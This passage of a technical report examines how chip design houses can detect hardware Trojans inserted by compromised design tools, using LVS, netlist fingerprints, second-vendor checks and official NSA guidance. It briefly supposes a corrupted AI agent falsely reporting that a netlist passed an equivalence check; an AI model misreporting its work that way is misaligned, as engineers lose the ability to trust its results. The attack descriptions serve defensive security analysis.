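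The result depends on the rules being correct. KLayout's first script wrongly treats separate n-wells (the regions that hold p-type transistors) as connected, an error that the manual documents and corrects in a later script. In commercial flows the rules normally come from the foundry, but engineers can often add their own, so an attacker who could edit those additions could weaken the check.

### Recovering gates from a layout

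LVS software already converts GDSII to a netlist, which Basu and colleagues said no program could do. But it produces a netlist of transistors, and a netlist of gates is much easier to compare with RTL.

*ReGDS* (Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to identify the logic gates in a chip layout. The researchers gave Siemens's Calibre a complete layout and, as the reference, a netlist containing a single inverter. The comparison failed, as they expected, but Calibre still wrote out every transistor and connection it had found. Their own program then searched that output for groups of transistors that matched gates in the foundry's library.

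The researchers tested the program on 38 circuits laid out in Cadence's Innovus for a 40-nanometre TSMC process, and it assigned every transistor to a gate. The largest circuit, a RISC-V processor, had 7.37 million transistors, and finding its gates took about 16 minutes. The researchers used Cadence's Conformal to confirm that the recovered netlists matched the originals. Conformal could not pair more than 10,000 flip-flops in the four circuits that had the most, so they checked those circuits in parts. Equivalence checkers pair flip-flops mostly by name, and a netlist rebuilt from shapes probably lacks most of the original names.

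Rajarathnam and colleagues meant this as a warning that someone at a foundry could steal a customer's design. A design house could use the same method to check its layout against its RTL without relying on a netlist from the layout tool.

The gate search's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transistors. At that rate, an average logic die in AMD's MI455X, with about 27 billion transistors, would take 39 days on the researchers' four-core desktop computer. Faster machines and repeated blocks should cut that time a lot. The researchers did not expect newer manufacturing processes to slow the gate search, but had not tested how those processes would affect Calibre's extraction.

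### Using one netlist for both checks

A simpler defence against the two-netlist attack needs no new software. The attack relies on giving the equivalence check an unaltered netlist and LVS an altered one that matches the altered layout.

The defence is to use the same netlist for the equivalence check and for LVS:

| Netlists used | RTL compared with netlist | Layout compared with netlist |
|---|---|---|
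| Healthy for equivalence, altered for LVS | Pass | Pass |
| Healthy for both | Pass | **Fail** |
| Altered for both | **Fail** | Pass |

To make sure the file is the same, engineers can calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. They should calculate it on a computer that the layout tool cannot write to, and check it again before running LVS.

Wong and colleagues write that LVS compares the layout with the original gate-level netlist. That netlist must be a later version than the one from synthesis, because the layout tool adds buffers and changes gates. In mflowgen, a system for building chip design flows, the LVS step uses a netlist that Innovus writes after place and route, according to the documentation page *Layout-vs-Schematic (LVS)*. Using a reference from Innovus, the tool under suspicion, is acceptable if engineers have proved that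 exact file equivalent to the RTL.

However, ordinary flows often use different files. According to mflowgen's *Route, Postroute, and Signoff*, Innovus writes three "slightly different versions" of the final netlist. The LVS version leaves out filler cells, which have no logic function and would cause false errors. Another version leaves out the cells that steady the power supply, because they slow down circuit simulation. Practice varies. In the Cadence user forum post *import physical verilog netlist in Virtuoso*, oAwad describes a command that includes fillers and adds power and ground connections.

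The differences between the two netlists can be large. Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, a tutorial on open-source chip design, lays out an AES circuit in which 97,238 of the 135,258 cells are fillers. Engineers are therefore used to seeing netlists that don't match, which would help hide an attack.

If a design house needs two versions, it can write a short program to compare them:

1. Remove fillers and other cells without a logic function from both files, using the foundry's list of such cells.
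2. Check that the power pins of every remaining gate connect to the right supply, then remove those connections.
3. Compare everything that is left, and treat any difference as an error.

Basu and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool could disconnect power from selected gates and record this only in the altered netlist, so the power pins need their own check. Naming a Trojan's gates as fillers would not help the attacker, because LVS recognises transistors by their shapes and would report the extra ones.

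The layout file needs a fingerprint too. In mflowgen's flow, Innovus exports the wires with empty spaces for the gates, and a later step copies in the gates' shapes from the library. LVS has to check the completed file, and the foundry has to receive that same file.

With these precautions, an attacker who corrupts the layout tool must also corrupt the LVS tool or the equivalence checker to hide added logic. Most design houses already use an LVS tool from a separate supplier, Siemens's Calibre. Someone still has to investigate the failures properly. According to mflowgen, LVS errors are very difficult to trace because a mismatch in one place can show up in another.

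### What LVS cannot judge

LVS checks whether two points on a chip are connected, and a wire counts as a connection even if it takes a long detour, runs too close to another wire or has too few vias. LVS would therefore pass most of the wiring and power faults that Basu and colleagues created, as long as every gate still had some connection to power. It can also compare transistor sizes, so it may reveal a gate that is weaker than the one in the reference netlist.

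Finding the other faults takes three more calculations. Extraction estimates the electrical resistance and capacitance of each wire from its shape and its distance from other wires. Timing analysis uses these values to calculate when signals arrive. Power analysis calculates how much voltage reaches each gate.

In the tutorial's AES circuit, extraction divides the wires into 161,601 segments and produces high, typical and low estimates of their resistance and capacitance. Under the slowest operating conditions, the most delayed signal arrives 0.97 nanoseconds before its deadline with the high estimate, 1.47 with the typical one and 2.00 with the low one. If a malicious extraction tool labelled the typical values as the high ones, engineers would overestimate the time to spare by half a nanosecond, or 2% of this circuit's clock cycle. The error could matter more on an advanced chip, where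 wires cause more delay than gates, as Wong and colleagues explain.

Power checks can also miss tampering, because they only test whether the voltage loss stays within a limit. The largest loss in the AES circuit is 0.05% of the supply voltage, while the usual limit is 2 to 5%, according to the tutorial. A malicious tool could raise the loss to 40 times its original level and the design would still pass, although the chip should still work.

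### Checking timing and power with another vendor's tools

A design house can buy a second tool from another company for each calculation. Synopsys's PrimeTime competes with Cadence's Tempus in timing analysis, and Synopsys's RedHawk-SC competes with Cadence's Voltus in power analysis. All three vendors sell extraction tools. The choice of suppliers for power analysis narrowed when Synopsys bought Ansys, which had owned RedHawk-SC. A firm that used Synopsys for layout and RedHawk-SC for power now depends on the same company for both.

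A second supplier's tool is not a fully independent check if it relies on the first tool's data. In mflowgen's flow, Synopsys's PrimeTime does the final timing analysis, but Cadence's Innovus supplies the timing requirements and the wires' resistance and capacitance. If Innovus reported normal resistance and capacitance for a faulty layout, PrimeTime would do its calculations correctly but get the layout's timing wrong.

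An independent analysis should start from the GDSII file that will go to the foundry. Another vendor's tool can extract the wires' electrical values from that file. A timing tool can then combine those values with a separate copy of the gate library and the engineers' own timing requirements. This would expose the wiring faults in the two-netlist attack, because the false netlist would no longer affect the result.

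Basu and colleagues argue that two vendors are very unlikely to insert the same kind of fault, so matching results are good evidence that a design is clean. But timing results seldom match exactly, even when nobody has tampered with the tools. According to mflowgen, users should expect slightly different figures after placement and after the final analysis, although Cadence software produces both. Tools also simplify in different ways. The extraction program in the AES tutorial does not track very weak electrical coupling (below 0.1 femtofarads) between individual pairs of wires, so a program with a different cut-off would calculate slightly different delays.

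A tampered tool could hide a fault within this normal disagreement. Suppose a chip has a clock cycle of 500 picoseconds, and two untampered tools usually agree to within 20. One signal is 10 picoseconds late. An untampered tool reports this correctly, but the tampered tool reports that the signal is 8 picoseconds early. The 18-picosecond difference looks normal, so engineers who rely on the tampered tool for sign-off would ignore it and miss the fault.

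Engineers would remove the fault if they fixed every signal that either tool reported as late. They would not need to decide which tool was right, a problem that was Basu and colleagues' main worry about using two vendors. But they would sometimes use larger gates or add buffers unnecessarily, making the chip larger and increasing its power use. A malicious tool could report false delays to cause this in a competitor's chip.

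Design houses can measure the normal disagreement between two timing tools by running both on the designs of chips they have already made. They can then investigate any signal on which the tools differ by more than usual, or any group of signals on which one tool is always more optimistic. Engineers also run manufactured chips at increasing clock speeds to find their limits. If nearly all the chips are slower than predicted, the timing analysis may be wrong, although the manufacturing process is another possible cause.

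### Open-source tools and closed foundry kits

The AES tutorial checks a complete layout without commercial software. OpenROAD places the gates, draws the wires and analyses timing and power. Two other programs, Magic and KLayout, each write a GDSII file, and KLayout compares the two. Both also check the layout against the manufacturing rules. Magic then extracts the transistors, and Netgen compares them with the reference netlist.

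Writing the layout with both Magic and KLayout and comparing the results would reveal tampering by either program alone. Both programs start from OpenROAD's version of the design, so the comparison would not reveal a Trojan that OpenROAD had already added, and the layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check would have to find it.

The tutorial uses SKY130, a 130-nanometre process with a public design kit. Wong and colleagues report that the few fully open kits cover processes about that old or older, while foundries release other kits only under confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore cannot set up these checks for a 5-nanometre chip. But the company designing the chip already has the foundry's kit and could translate the LVS rules for KLayout if its agreement allows it.

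LVS would be the most realistic check to translate. KLayout's inverter example needs only nine layers of shapes and two types of transistor. An advanced AI processor can have 19 layers of metal alone and many more types of transistor, but LVS still requires only rules for recognising components and a list of which layers connect. The manufacturing rules are far longer, and extraction needs the foundry's data on how its wires behave. Errors in translating the rules or the data could cause false alarms or hide real faults.

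KLayout can compare two GDSII files shape by shape, for any process and without a foundry kit. If engineers make a late repair to a 5-nanometre chip, they can use it to confirm that nothing else in the layout has changed. This protects a layout they have already checked, but it cannot show that the original layout was clean.

### Comparing finished chips with the layout

A design house can also check whether the foundry made what the layout describes. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made ten small changes to each chip's layout file, so that the chip and the file differed as they would if a foundry had added a Trojan. Another team had to find the differences.

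The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then aligned the images with the layout, searched for gates where the layout had only fillers, and compared each of the other gates with a reference image of the same type of gate.

| Process | Cells examined | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Imaging time |
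|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip, where gates of different types looked more alike. Each chip had only six replacements, so the 50% detection rate for replacements on that chip is a rough estimate. The 360 false alarms are manageable, since an engineer could review them all in a day at a minute each. One of the researchers suggests in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the changes they missed.

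Size is a bigger obstacle for AI chips. The team examined less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and photographing all of it at the same speed would take one microscope more than three and a half years. Smaller transistors would take even longer because they would need more detailed images. The process also destroys the chip, so it can only be used on samples.

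Published research is well behind current manufacturing. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits from hardware. Among the papers on photographing chips, most that named a manufacturing process used one between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four covered the FinFET transistors that came next, and none covered the gate-all-around transistors now used at 2 nanometres. The review concludes that current processes "cannot be properly verified". Government laboratories may be able to do more than they publish.

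Comparing images of a chip with its layout would not reveal a Trojan inserted by a design tool, even if the images were perfect, because the layout would contain the Trojan too. Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is clean and that any tampering happens during manufacture or transport. Their method could also miss tampering by a foundry that changed only the wiring, because it examines just the layer that contains the gates.

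To find a Trojan inserted by a design tool this way, engineers would have to photograph every layer of the chip, rebuild the netlist and compare it with the RTL. Dust or uneven polishing can introduce errors at each step, and Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several copies of the chip. A design house has little reason to check its tools this way, because it can extract the same circuit from its GDSII file without a microscope. A data-centre operator that buys finished accelerators has no GDSII file, so it would need the images, but it would not normally have the RTL needed for the comparison.

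## What official guidance and surveys say about checking practice

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has published detailed reports on how to protect its own projects from corrupted design tools. Its Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of department organisations that includes the NSA, developed them. Most of the reports, which are listed in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, cover FPGAs. The first two devoted to ASICs came out on August 25, 2026.

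### Replaced copies and corrupted releases

In July 2022, the NSA defined three levels of assurance for both kinds of chip. A project's level depends on how much harm a failure would do to the country. At level 1, the expected attacker has a single point of access and spends less than six person-years of expert work on the target, according to the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LoA1 Best Practices*. At level 3, the expected attacker is a nation-state, possibly with several accomplices who hold security clearances.

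All three FPGA guides cover the risk of an attacker replacing a project's copy of a design tool. They tell projects to buy from authorised distributors, turn off automatic updates and work on protected computers, possibly on an isolated network. They also tell staff to compare the fingerprint of every delivered file, including installation scripts, with the one the vendor signed. The guides allow only public releases. This restriction is sensible because a custom patch gives an attacker an easy way to reach one customer, but it would be inconvenient for a design house waiting for an urgent bug fix.

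Under the NSA's guidance, a level 1 project has to check the tool's output only if the fingerprint is missing or wrong. A level 3 project should check the output even when the fingerprint matches, either by running an equivalence check or by repeating the build.

In a repeated build, a third party buys its own copy of the same tool version and runs it with the same RTL, scripts and settings. The two final files should be identical except for details such as timestamps. If they differ, engineers can compare the intermediate netlists to find where the difference began.

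Levels 2 and 3 also cover an attacker who alters the tool at the vendor. The vendor would then sign the corrupted release itself, so the NSA says fingerprints "would have no mitigating value". The NSA also considers it impractical for a single project to certify a vendor's software as clean. It recommends checking that the final file is equivalent to the RTL, and running the tool on an isolated network so that it cannot send the design to anyone.

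The guides do not offer a repeated build as a defence against a corrupted release, but it could still help in one case:

| How the tool was altered | Signed fingerprint | Repeated build | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced copy at one design house | Detects it | Detects it | Detects added logic |
| Official release that acts on a pattern in the design | Misses it | Misses it | Detects added logic |
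| Official release that acts only under the target's licence | Misses it | Detects it | Detects added logic |

In the second case, both copies receive the same design and add the same Trojan, so their files match. In the third case, the third party has a different licence, so its copy behaves normally and the files differ. The last column assumes that the checker is honest and that the RTL defines the behaviour in question.

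The guides' passages on tool attacks call for two copies of the same tool, not a rival vendor's tool. This omission matters less for FPGAs, because the FPGA maker's design suite and the equivalence checker usually come from different companies. For ASICs, Synopsys sells both a synthesis tool, Design Compiler, and an equivalence checker, Formality. A design house that followed the FPGA advice literally could check Design Compiler's output with Formality and still depend on one vendor.

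The level 3 guide also has rules for the RTL, where an equivalence check doesn't help. Someone other than the author must review the code, and every function must trace back to an approved requirement. Reviewers must also approve every script that produces a netlist. Projects may accept purchased circuit blocks only as readable source code, and two people with clearances must examine each block unless JFAC has already reviewed it. Commercial design houses would find the source code requirement hard to meet, because sellers often encrypt their blocks or deliver them as finished layouts.

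### Whom the guidance binds

The level 1 guide makes each military project responsible for the protections, including those its subcontractors carry out. A supplier's statement that it has dealt with a threat is not enough, and the NSA counts software vendors among these suppliers. A certificate from Synopsys saying its tools were clean would therefore not satisfy the guide.

None of this automatically binds commercial chip companies. Chesebrough (2023) explained that Defense Department policy applies to the department's own organisations, "not contractors". A company has to meet the requirements only if a contracting officer writes them into its contract. A separate rule requires accredited suppliers for ASICs designed, made or adapted for a specific military use, although Rambus notes that projects can request a waiver.

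Nvidia, AMD and Google can therefore design standard accelerators without following the guidance. Selling some of them to the military would not by itself require the companies to follow it, but a contract for a custom military chip could.

The ASIC guidance is also a poor fit for the largest AI chips. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as help for government agencies and industry contractors. According to Rambus, it mainly covers single-die packages, and multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside its primary scope. AMD's MI455X, for example, has 12 logic dies. Each die could go through the recommended checks, but those checks would not cover the connections between dies.

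The NSA has so far published only the level 1 guide for ASICs, and IC News reports that two more will follow. In the FPGA series, protection against a corrupted vendor release starts at level 2. If the ASIC series follows the same plan, the NSA has not yet published the most relevant advice for this threat.

The U.S. military's strategy also depends on the processes that leading chip companies already use to protect their designs, according to a 2022 congressional committee report quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. If those companies do not check Synopsys's output with a rival's tool, the strategy gives the military no extra protection against Synopsys.

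US civilian guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop to gather advice on security standards for semiconductors and published a summary of the discussions.

### Standards for cars, aircraft and spacecraft

Safety standards have dealt with faulty design tools for much longer, but they focus on accidents. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronics in cars, companies are expected to consider whether an error in a tool could affect safety and how likely they are to catch it. If they are very likely to catch it, they do not have to prove that the tool is reliable. DO-254, the American standard for aircraft electronics, has a similar rule for tools whose output a company checks independently. European regulators use the same text as ED-80.

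Like the NSA's advice, these standards let a company trust a tool's output without trusting the tool. Siemens (2025) promotes equivalence checking as an independent way to verify the tools that build a design, and says aerospace, car and nuclear companies have adopted it. Nvidia sells chips for cars, so some of its engineers already work to ISO 26262. ECSS, which sets standards for European space projects, also has a quality standard that covers ASICs.

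A check that is good enough for safety may not be good enough for security. If it catches 99% of accidental errors, few will get through, but an attacker who knows how the check works can choose a change that it misses.

China's Ministry of State Security has urged organisations with classified information to use Chinese chips. Buying chips from a different country changes who could tamper with them, but someone still has to check them.

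### What surveys measure

The best-known survey of how engineers check chips comes from Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group. According to Siemens, the 2022 edition found that 87% of FPGA projects let significant bugs reach production. The 2024 edition found that only 14% of ASIC projects produced a chip that worked well enough on the first attempt to avoid another round of manufacturing, down from 24% in 2022.

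Siemens sells checking tools and uses the 87% figure in a presentation promoting them, so it benefits from alarming results. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because an FPGA team can often fix its design after delivery and so has less reason to find every bug beforehand than a team that would have to pay for new masks.

The survey measures ordinary quality control. Many of the bugs are probably mistakes in the RTL, which an equivalence check would miss because it uses the RTL as its reference. The results therefore suggest that a Trojan already in the RTL might escape notice, especially since it would be deliberately hidden, unlike an ordinary bug. They are much weaker evidence about whether a Trojan inserted by a synthesis or layout tool would escape notice.

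To measure checking practice, a survey would have to record which company's equivalence checker a team uses, where its LVS reference comes from and how often engineers approve unexplained differences. The bug and first-silicon figures don't include any of this information.

### Checking an accelerator stage by stage

Suppose a design house makes an accelerator with Design Compiler and IC Compiler II, both from Synopsys. It could check each stage as follows:

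| Stage | Producing tool | Usual check | Rival's check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Engineers, suppliers or AI agents | Simulation in VCS | Simulation in Xcelium; proofs in Jasper | Triggers that no test or proof covers |
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler | Formality, using Design Compiler's guide file | Conformal | Behaviour the RTL leaves open |
| Layout: logic | IC Compiler II | Formality on one netlist; Calibre LVS with another | Conformal and Calibre LVS with the same netlist | Errors in the gate library or LVS rules |
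| Layout: timing | IC Compiler II | PrimeTime, with wire data from Synopsys's StarRC | Tempus, with wire data that Cadence's Quantus extracts from the GDSII file | Delays within the tools' normal disagreement |
| Layout: power | IC Compiler II | RedHawk-SC | Voltus | Voltage losses within the limit |
| Factory tests | Synopsys's TestMAX | TestMAX's own coverage report | Siemens's Tessent, run on the same tests | Defects that neither tool models |

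The "usual" column shows a plausible Synopsys-based arrangement, not any particular company's practice. It already includes Calibre, a rival's program, because the leading foundries require it.

The RTL needs the most attention because no later check can make up for a Trojan missed there. The other gaps are narrower, and a design house can reduce several of them with stricter rules, such as banning undefined behaviour in the RTL.

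### How many vendors an attacker needs

The same example shows how many vendors an attacker would have to compromise to change what the chip computes without failing a check. The count assumes that the RTL, gate library, scripts and computers are clean.

In the first arrangement, Formality checks the netlist, and IC Compiler II writes a separate reference netlist for LVS. An attacker needs to compromise only Synopsys, because a corrupted IC Compiler II could carry out the two-netlist attack. Unmodified copies of Formality and Calibre would both pass the design.

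In the second arrangement, Conformal compares the RTL with the final netlist. Engineers record that file's fingerprint and use the identical file for LVS. The two checks then form a chain:

```
Conformal:  the RTL and the final netlist compute the same function
Calibre:    the final netlist and the layout contain the same circuit
therefore:  the RTL and the layout compute the same function
```

If the layout computes something else, at least one of the first two lines must be false. An attacker at Synopsys would therefore also have to corrupt a second vendor's tool, either Cadence's Conformal or Siemens's Calibre.

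Making only one of the two changes does not help:

| RTL check | LVS reference | LVS tool | Smallest set of vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Separate netlist | Calibre | Synopsys |
| Conformal | Separate netlist | Calibre | Synopsys |
| Formality | Same netlist | Calibre | Synopsys |
| Conformal | Same netlist | IC Validator | Synopsys |
| Conformal | Same netlist | Calibre | Synopsys and either Cadence or Siemens |

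A design house that buys Conformal but keeps the separate LVS reference does not increase the number of vendors that would have to be compromised. Fingerprinting the netlist but keeping Formality does not increase it either, because Synopsys could corrupt Design Compiler and Formality together.

Using Calibre can also reduce the number of tools an attacker must corrupt to one. Many design houses use it to add dummy metal to the layout or to merge in the shapes of the gates. If Calibre writes the final file and also runs LVS on it, a corrupted version could add a Trojan and then pass the layout. Running LVS again in Cadence's Pegasus would prevent this. For the dummy metal, engineers could instead use KLayout to list the shapes Calibre added and confirm that none forms a transistor or touches a working wire.

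Shared data and software are another weakness. The foundry supplies the gate library and normally the LVS rules, so an attacker at the foundry might mislead several vendors' tools at once. AI agents could create a similar problem if the same agent software ran both the design tools and the checks. A corrupted agent could falsely report that a netlist had passed Conformal's check, so engineers should collect the results directly from the computer that runs the checks.

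One attacker may also be able to compromise two vendors. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), addresses the danger of supply chain participants working together. A government with power over both vendors would not need them to cooperate with each other. Still, secret changes to two vendors' products should be harder to make and hide than a change to one.

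The count covers only logic. Synopsys alone could still make the chip slower or less reliable if it supplies the timing and power checks as well as the layout tool.

### What the second arrangement costs

Vendors negotiate prices privately, so any estimate is rough. The following one uses illustrative quantities and prices. It assumes the design house already has Calibre, needs Conformal for a year and divides its accelerator into 200 blocks. Each comparison uses 16 processor cores for ten hours, and engineers repeat the full set 30 times as the design changes.

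| Item | Assumption | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal licences | 10 at $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Engineers | 4 at $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Computing | 960,000 core-hours at $0.05 | $48,000 |
| Fingerprints | A few minutes per file | Almost nothing |
| **Total** | | **About $3.2 million** |

Even if licences cost five times as much, the total would be about $11 million, far less than the $50 to $100 million it costs to correct an advanced chip after manufacture.

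The licences could also cost much less, because a company with a broad Cadence contract may already have Conformal in its bundle. Engineers' time would then be the main expense, and it is the hardest to predict because some comparisons may need days of manual work to finish.

Engineers could make the comparisons easier by turning off some of Design Compiler's optimisations, but that could cost more than it saves. If a company spends $1 billion on manufacturing and the chip becomes 1% larger, the extra silicon costs roughly $10 million, about three times the estimated cost of the checks. The NSA suggests two cheaper ways to make a comparison easier. One is to check after each design step, so the checker handles fewer changes at once. The other is to give the checker a file of hints about which parts of the two versions correspond. This is safe as long as the checker proves each hint before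 using it.

Ordinary bugs would probably not justify the expense, because Formality already catches most of the accidental errors that Conformal would. The main reason to use a second supplier is to guard against sabotage. If an undetected Trojan would cost the company $1 billion, for example through a recall, spending $3.2 million is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.32 percentage points, but nobody has good enough data to say whether it does. Fingerprinting the netlist costs so little that a design house that already uses Conformal and Calibre should do it anyway.

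### When the tools disagree

If two vendors' tools disagree, a design house can stop the release and investigate before it knows which tool is wrong. This answers Basu and colleagues' objection to using two vendors, which is that a disagreement does not show which tool is at fault.

Logical disagreements are usually easier to settle. If Conformal finds that the netlist differs from the RTL, it gives an input for which their outputs differ. Engineers can try that input in simulators from two other suppliers, or work through a small block by hand. If the outputs do differ, the netlist is wrong, but engineers still have to find out whether a bug, a bad setting or an attack caused the difference. If the outputs match, the error is probably in Conformal or its settings.

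A comparison that never finishes is harder to resolve because it gives engineers nothing to test. They can divide the block into smaller parts or synthesise it again with fewer optimisations. If they approved the block because Formality passed it, they would again be relying on a single vendor for that block.

Stopping a release causes delay, but usually much less than discovering the problem later. Suppose the checks leave 50 unexplained differences and each takes an engineer two days. Four engineers could clear them in 25 working days, whereas a correction after manufacture delays the product by six to twelve months. Because most of the 50 would be harmless, engineers might start approving them without a proper look. If they did that for one difference in ten, a real Trojan among the 50 would have about a 10% chance of getting through.

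When two builds do not match, the NSA tells projects to contact the software vendor and JFAC. The vendor can help with an ordinary bug, but if the attacker works there, the call could warn them. Before contacting the vendor, a design house should save the tool, its input files and both results on a computer the vendor cannot reach.

The NSA also wants a record of who made each decision, when and why, and wants the people who test a design to be separate from those who create it. A design house could apply both rules by having a second engineer, who is not responsible for the release date, approve each unexplained difference.
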